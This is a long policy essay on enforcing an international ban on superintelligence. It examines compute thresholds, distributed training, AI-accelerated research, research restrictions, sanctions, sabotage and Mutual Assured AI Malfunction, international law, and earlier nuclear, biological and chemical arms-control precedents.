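Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable with little computation. Ho cites a 2023 study in which individual techniques usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. A tenfold gain would let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like an older one trained with 10^25.

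A law can count fine-tuning towards the training total, but the computation a finished model uses to answer questions isn't training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that this may not matter if a model needs a large cluster to do enough of that computation to become dangerous, because inspectors would already be watching large clusters. That protection would also weaken over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate that the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year.

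Open-weight models allow a violator to skip pre-training, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would be hard to enforce, because the draft would also let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, those chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. The danger depends on the starting model, since a violator has less left to do if better open-weight models are already in circulation when a ban begins.

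### Training across many small sites

Developers can also split a large training run among sites that each look harmless, if they can reduce the data traffic between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that a version with compressed updates needs about a hundredth of the usual network capacity.

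In March 2026 more than 70 contributors finished training Covenant-72B over the public internet, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Its score on a general knowledge test was close to that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

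Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers have reported only an early stage of training. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that it ran on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that it trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre and that the chips achieved at least 30% of their rated performance. At 30%, the 48 chips would need about seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The run is good evidence that slow connections no longer rule out training a large model, but not that anyone can do it quickly.

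Epoch AI found that the computation used in distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 439*). If both trends continued, distributed runs would close the thousandfold gap with the frontier in about five years. Epoch AI thinks this would take an astounding amount of resources, and growth from a small base rarely stays so fast. But a violator only has to reach the threshold, which is well below the frontier. Covenant-72B already used about half the computation needed to reach the MIRI limit, and another year of 20-fold growth would take a run of its size to 10^25 FLOP.

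A site with 16 H100s running at a fifth of their rated speed performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Ignoring delays between sites, a violator would need five such sites to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, 50 to reach 10^25 and 5,000 to reach 10^27. Running five secret sites seems easy, but 5,000 would be hard to hide. Barnett suggests limiting the memory at unmonitored sites, since large models need a lot of it, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between the sites, though a competent violator might disguise that traffic.

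### When AI speeds up the research

All these routes depend on research, and AI is making research faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to three times and reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

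Doubling the pace of AI progress could more than double the effect on a compute threshold. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better software triples what that compute can achieve, for a combined 15-fold gain. Making two years' progress in one would require a 225-fold gain (15 × 15). If compute still grew only fivefold, software would have to supply the other 45-fold. This illustration may exaggerate the problem. Infobae notes that METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

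Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but a regulator can't decide how quickly to lower a threshold without such evidence. A government could demand it from domestic companies but would have to guess at progress abroad.

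Some researchers worry that AI research could keep accelerating even without more chips or people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two conditions for this. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of research effort must at least double the amount of research that a given set of chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a doubling of effort multiplies that amount by about 2.1, which barely meets the second condition, and the margin of error is wide. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such acceleration.

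The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and for training new models. Ho expects a shortage of this computation to make runaway progress less likely, and a compute threshold would make the shortage worse. But if AI can improve itself on a fixed supply of chips, the enforcer would have to both limit training and stop existing models from doing AI research, which means monitoring how people use them.

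### Lowering the limit and withholding weights

The simplest response is to lower the threshold regularly. If a regulator cut a limit of 10^25 FLOP threefold each year, the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years, a quarter of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The legislature would need to delegate the power to lower the limit, since it could hardly pass a new statute every year. The regulator could check whether it was cutting fast enough by testing the best legal models. If models trained at the limit kept scoring higher, it would need to cut faster.

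Each cut to the threshold makes the ban more expensive and harder to enforce. The ban then covers more harmless projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or inspections do. Eventually a home computer might be able to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

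A government could also ban developers from publishing the weights of capable models. This would stop new models from becoming starting points for violators, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have. It would also deprive outside researchers of models they can study freely, including for safety work. The United States has been reluctant to go this far. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but it exempted published ones. A ban on publication also wouldn't stop theft, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

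### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the ban, such as work on distributed training. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main reason is that training needs steadily less computation, which would otherwise force enforcers to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. They also fear that another discovery like the Transformer might come without warning. The 2024 study attributes a 7.2-fold gain to the Transformer alone, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Finally, somebody might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current ones.

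MIRI's treaty text, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would have each country set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. International inspectors could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track researchers' jobs and whereabouts.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, covers how countries could check that others were complying. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, although counting every software engineer would bring the total to tens of millions. The paper lists 28 possible measures, aimed at secret state projects, established AI companies and rogue academics.

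It favours using intelligence gathering and whistleblowers against secret projects. Whistleblowers might receive rewards or asylum for their families. At known companies, AI could review code for forbidden work and show human inspectors only the suspicious parts. Inspectors could also check whether training runs in monitored data centres used any new methods, which would be evidence of secret research. This check would also make it harder for a secret project to use the largest clusters.

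The main difficulty is that early research needs little equipment. About half the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and the paper identifies no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers usually need more chips to confirm a result. As AI replaces human researchers, secret research will become harder to detect, although monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

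Perfect detection may not be necessary. The paper's guess is that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting research to 10% would reduce the annual gain in training efficiency from threefold to about 12%. A capability that needs 100,000 chips would then take 21 years to need only 10,000, instead of two. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and a ban would remove some of that duplication. But even a threefold slowdown would extend those two years to about six.

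Critics object that such a ban would suppress free inquiry far beyond research on superintelligence. A better training algorithm might improve a medical model as much as a general one, and its inventor may not know which use will matter. Scher and colleagues reply that the rules could be narrow and allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Supporters can also cite the US Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. But weapon design is a much smaller field than machine learning, and American courts are hostile to bans on publication. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

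The surveillance would be intrusive too, and a government could use it against political opponents. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold unprecedented power. This risk is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't justify every way of preventing it. Whistleblower programmes and reviews of large training runs threaten civil liberties much less than tracking scientists' movements. A democracy could adopt those first and see how much they achieved.

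### When other countries keep publishing

If one country restricts research, its threshold will become less effective as fast as foreign scientists publish improvements, because its own developers could read those papers and use the methods in secret. Some researchers might also move abroad to continue their work. The restriction could still slow progress worldwide if the country did a large share of the research, as the United States does, and if other countries relied on its discoveries. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers keep a meaningful part of their efficiency gains to themselves. If American companies stopped making such discoveries, their rivals would have fewer to copy or steal, but would still make their own.

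A one-country ban on open weights would do even less about abilities that foreign models already have. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, and an American law can't withdraw them. The US government could bar American cloud companies from hosting or fine-tuning foreign models above a certain level, but this would hinder businesses more than a determined individual with a copy of the weights. The ban would be most useful for American models well ahead of anything published elsewhere, because it would keep their weights out of circulation until foreign developers caught up.

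A treaty could slow the erosion by applying the same research limits in every member state, but it wouldn't stop the erosion. Members could still do small experiments in secret, countries outside the treaty could still publish, and the open-weight models would remain. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a better method. The treaty would also need a quick way to lower its threshold. If every change required all members to ratify an amendment, a new limit could be years out of date before it took effect, whereas a single government could change its own threshold by regulation.

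## Sanctions, sabotage and force against a state that refuses

A government that finds a forbidden project in another country has to decide how much pressure to apply if the host refuses to close it. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lists responses that escalate from an appeal to the UN Security Council, trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans to cyber operations and military strikes. A state or informal coalition could try all of these without a treaty, but the measures would have to work within the violator's breakout time, the time it needs to build a forbidden system after abandoning the ban. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, a project with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about four months.

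### Economic pressure

Sanctions fail more often than they succeed. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 cases, mostly from the twentieth century, and judged about a third at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier version of their list and accepted only five. These counts probably understate the effect of threats, because a government that gives in early never faces the sanctions. Even successful sanctions can take years to work. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, more than eight years after the UN first imposed sanctions.

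A government can restrict access to its market within days, but a large economy can retaliate just as quickly. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on rare-earth exports. About a month later the two governments suspended most of the increases. Governments can impose financial sanctions just as quickly, but the sanctions can be slow to change the target's behaviour. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia was still fighting three years later.

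Pressure on a single company has sometimes worked within months. In April 2018 the United States barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken export rules. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. By July it had paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government. But ZTE couldn't make its products without a steady supply of American parts. An AI developer that already had its chips could finish a four-month training run before shortages stopped it.

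Sanctions on a large supplier can also hurt the countries that impose them. When the United States sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018, the world price of aluminium rose about 30% in two weeks. American officials soon gave buyers more time to comply, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Rusal's owner gave up control.

Visa bans are a weaker tool. By September 2020 the United States had revoked the visas of more than 1,000 Chinese students and researchers over alleged military ties, with no obvious effect on Chinese policy. A broad visa ban on a violator's AI researchers might even help that state, because some of them would go home and work for it.

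### Covert disruption and military attack

Sabotage acts directly on the project, so it doesn't depend on changing a government's mind. But it may do limited damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

The same percentage of damage would barely slow a training run. If the project with 100,000 H100s lost 11% of its chips and could keep using the rest, its four-month run would take about two weeks longer. Losing half the chips would add four months, and losing 90% would stretch the run to more than three years. These figures assume that the project can't replace the lost chips and has copies of the partly trained model elsewhere. Export controls would make an attack more effective by slowing replacement.

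MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually kept advancing, but more slowly, and the essay's author had never seen sabotage or air strikes halt development completely. The results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

Military attack can do far more damage. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at two sites, according to ECFR's *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the Pentagon estimated the strikes had set Iran back one to two years and Israel's atomic energy commission estimated "many years", while the head of the UN's nuclear agency thought Iran could resume enrichment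 within months.

By October 2026 the agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites, according to Darik News' *Унищожена ли е ядрената програма на Иран?*. That doesn't settle the argument, partly because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The strikes also set back verification. Iran still hasn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and it has never let them into another enrichment plant that it declared in 2025 (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

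On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). A few drones therefore caused an outage longer than the four-month training run.

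AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the disruption was local and that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), but a government that expected an attack would keep copies of its model in several places. Strikes can therefore destroy the chips a project needs to continue, but they can't reliably destroy an existing model.

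### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the main theory of how states could restrain one another without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that letting a rival build superintelligence first is too dangerous for any major power, because the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and might be able to dominate everyone else. Under MAIM, other states will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to start.

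The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM states act before the danger arrives. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and adds that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

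Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will probably practice MAIM anyway and should make it more stable. They want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, to begin with mild measures so that a rival can back down, and to avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that others panic. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a system with better verification.

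MAIM differs from a ban because it is meant to stop any one state from gaining dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney says its supporters want the United States and China to advance slowly together, each under threat from the other. The two countries could eventually cross a ban's threshold at the same time, and neither would have a reason to sabotage the other. To enforce a ban, states would have to make the same threats against anyone who crossed the threshold, even a partner that posed no military danger.

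MAIM works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance and sabotage it in time without starting a war. They also need a roughly shared idea of what counts as a bid.

### Noticing a bid and stopping it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the theory assumes. Hendrycks has suggested that other states should act when a rival fully automates AI research, which satellites can't detect. Even METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, was uncertain how much AI had accelerated the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen documents and informants, and be confident enough to justify an attack.

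Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign laboratories, which have poor security, and that threats would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls the second argument circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. It could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but that would be ordinary coercion, with all the problems of sanctions.

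People also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. MIRI warns that automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Even if they are right, a government could take several months to be sure of what it had found.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. The attacks on Amazon support their point about data centres, but those sites were in small countries close to Iran. Mazarr's objection also depends on how many sites would have to be hit. Destroying a few of the largest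 might be enough to stop a frontier run today, but this would become less effective as developers got better at training across many small sites.

Even sabotage that usually works might not deter a state. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well try. In the earlier game where winning is attractive, a state gets 3 if both sides stop and 4 if it builds the system alone. Suppose sabotage defeats its attempt with probability *p*, leaving it with 3 minus any further loss, *c*. The attempt is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + (3 − *c*)*p*, or 4 − *p*(1 + *c*), on average. Stopping is at least as good only if *p* is at least 1/(1 + *c*).

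If the state loses nothing but the forbidden project, *c* is 0 and sabotage has to be certain to succeed. A 50% chance of success is enough if *c* is 1, and a 25% chance if *c* is 3. In practice *c* is above 0, because a failed project wastes billions of dollars. But to raise it much further, a rival would have to threaten things other than the project. MIRI calls this deterrence by punishment and considers it much more likely to escalate than making the project fail.

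Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a weak defence of using it to enforce a ban, which has to prevent the state from finishing the system.

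### Agreeing on a line without starting a war

AI developers improve their models in small steps, so a state could approach automated research without doing anything that clearly justified an attack. MIRI compares this to a country taking disputed territory a little at a time. Developers might also cross a line by accident, because a new model's abilities are hard to predict.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But attacking a power grid is obviously hostile, whereas training a model is normal business for a private company. Its executives may not know that a foreign government regards their next model as a threat.

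MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering too many of them in one place, because outsiders can monitor those more easily. States could enforce such a line without a treaty by adopting the same compute threshold and announcing that they would respond to anyone who exceeded it. The announcement would be clearer than a warning about "dominance", but it would require states to threaten force over projects that might be harmless.

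Sabotage could lead to war if states misjudge one another. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may attack because of a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* similarly notes that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but it predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to stop.

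Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that neither is tempted to try. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for societies to adapt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. These measures might well make war less likely, but they would make a ban harder to enforce, because an attack would be less likely to stop a forbidden training run.

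### Why threats and agreements depend on each other

Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a treaty both want verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty but that more stable forms include both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly finds that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. Inspections would help each side see the other's work, but they require the other side's consent.

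The MIRI draft relies on threats. Its Article XII would let any member, as a last resort, sabotage or attack a project aimed at superintelligence, whether or not the violator had signed. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that members may have to go to war with a state that refuses to stop.

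The draft tries to make force less likely to escalate. A member that attacks would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Governments could publish similar rules for themselves without a treaty, but they couldn't make a rival promise to accept an attack.

### Who could coerce the United States or China?

A small state that imports its chips is the easiest to coerce. A coalition could cut off its supplies, banks and access to foreign cloud services, and could credibly threaten force if these measures failed. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes a scenario in which the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain jointly warn such a state, and few leaders seem likely to defy them. North Korea shows that a determined government can withstand sanctions for years, but a frontier AI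 project needs far more foreign equipment than a small nuclear arsenal does.

That coalition already includes the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to coerce. If the United States refused a ban, its allies would have some economic leverage through the chip supply chain. But they rely on American protection, and withholding new supplies wouldn't stop the chips already in American data centres. China could withhold minerals or turn to sabotage, at the risk of war with a nuclear power. The United States would face the same risk if it attacked China.

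Delaney puts the chance that Beijing would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If it did, Delaney sees a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China could hold back an American project in this way. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely. Mazarr would presumably put the 70% figure lower, since most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't yet see a decisive disadvantage approaching.

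The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues wouldn't remove this asymmetry. Inspecting a suspicious site would require unanimous approval from a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

### What international law allows

A state doesn't need the Security Council's permission to impose sanctions. The UN Charter doesn't forbid a government from restricting its own trade, freezing assets in its banks or refusing visas, although trade agreements and other rules can limit these measures. China rejects sanctions that the Council hasn't approved, but this doesn't prevent other states from imposing them.

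Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both the use of force against another state and the threat of it, so a public promise to bomb another state's data centres could itself be illegal. The law on cyber operations is less settled. Many governments would treat an operation that destroyed equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about operations that only interrupt a computer's work.

The UN Charter allows force when the Security Council authorises it under Chapter VII. That takes nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the Council could act against a small state that no permanent member protects, but not against the United States or China. It can move quickly when the permanent members agree. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test.

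Without the Council's approval, a state would have to claim self-defence. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may justify pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja also think states could come to regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. This argument is difficult to make under current law, because training a model isn't an armed attack, and the danger may be months away and experts may dispute it. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel said would produce nuclear weapons.

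The law is unlikely to stop a powerful government that believes its survival is at stake. The UN Security Council didn't condemn the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning them. But legality affects how many countries will join a coalition, allow the use of their bases or share intelligence. Even the MIRI draft treaty couldn't settle for its members whether using force is legal, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in any other treaty.

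## What earlier bans achieved with and without treaties

Scientists and governments have restrained dangerous technologies without a treaty, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme while belonging to a treaty that forbade it. Whether a ban worked seems to have depended at least as much on how valuable the banned item was, how easily outsiders could see it, how many people could make it, and who paid for enforcement as on having a treaty. Supporters of an AI treaty often cite earlier treaties, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments on AI.

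### Restraint without a treaty

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. Nobody had the legal power to stop the work, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety rules, which the US government later made a condition of its research grants.

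The pause was easy to observe because it lasted only seven months and scientists just had to wait. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public money. However, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet government set up a large weapons programme in this period to exploit new biotechnologies, including recombinant DNA.

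National laws against cloning human babies have lasted without a worldwide treaty. Dozens of countries passed them after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001, but governments couldn't agree on whether it should also ban cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal statute against human cloning. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Few people want one, and the method is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

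A small team can easily break such a rule, as happened with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in violation of Chinese regulations. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the babies had been born. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop developers before they built the system.

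Exporters can also restrain buyers without a treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, seven exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group whose members apply common export rules under their own laws. France, a major supplier, took part from the start but didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

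Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea, which relied on American protection, gave up its weapons programme. Pakistan enriched uranium instead and tested bombs in 1998. Its centrifuges used parts from European companies and designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan later admitted to supplying Iran, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). In 2008 the supplier countries relaxed their own rules by exempting India, which has never joined the NPT.

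The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar record. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after Western governments restricted supplies and pressured it. North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. Both groups of suppliers slowed countries that depended on their members, but determined buyers found other sellers or learned to make the goods themselves, much as China is doing with chips.

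### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons, and cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons for every member but provided for no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it for nearly two decades. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on biological weapons, many of them under the cover of civilian ministries and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. American officials suspected a violation after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.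 Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans couldn't prove otherwise. The full scale of the programme emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The programme employed tens of thousands of people, although many didn't know its purpose. If only 1,000 of them understood it, one revealing defection in 15 years implies that each had about a 0.007% chance per year of exposing it. The earlier example of a secret data centre used 0.1%, even for frightened staff. Informants might therefore take longer to expose a large AI project in a closed state than that example suggests.

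In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Suspicions of cheating continue, and in 2025 the State Department assessed that North Korea has a national offensive biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

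### Treaties with inspectors

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members, which must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and no country has built one while under NPT inspection, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining the treaty, and North Korea tested its first bomb after leaving it.

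Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors visited the sites that Iraq declared but missed a secret programme, which was discovered in 1991 after Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. CSIS cites experts who think Iraq might then have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. The IAEA responded by checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

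In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has kept its weapons anyway. Other governments had years of warning but no acceptable way to stop a country that could shell Seoul and had China as a neighbour and ally.

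Iran's case shows that inspections are valuable but depend on consent. After inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in 2003, Iran suspended enrichment and signed the Additional Protocol. In August 2005 it restarted uranium conversion and removed the IAEA's seals from a plant at Isfahan. The 2015 nuclear deal restored close monitoring, but the United States left it in 2018, and American and Israeli forces later bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

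In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it with attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency estimates that Iran has 972 pounds (441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors used to check that stockpile every week. Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* cites an IAEA document according to which the risk of a secret weapon was higher than before the February 2026 strikes. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

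The NPT has no enforcement mechanism, so the burden of enforcing it has fallen on individual states. The United States has carried the most, through security guarantees, sanctions and war. Some critics think a treaty can discourage enforcement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That argument is hard to reconcile with American policy towards Iran, but it fits the case of the Soviet biological programme better.

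Chemical weapons were easier to give up, because modern armies can protect their troops against them and have more useful weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, which fund an inspectorate called the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of weapons they had declared. China says it has dismantled a small programme, and by 2024 the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections to verify this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

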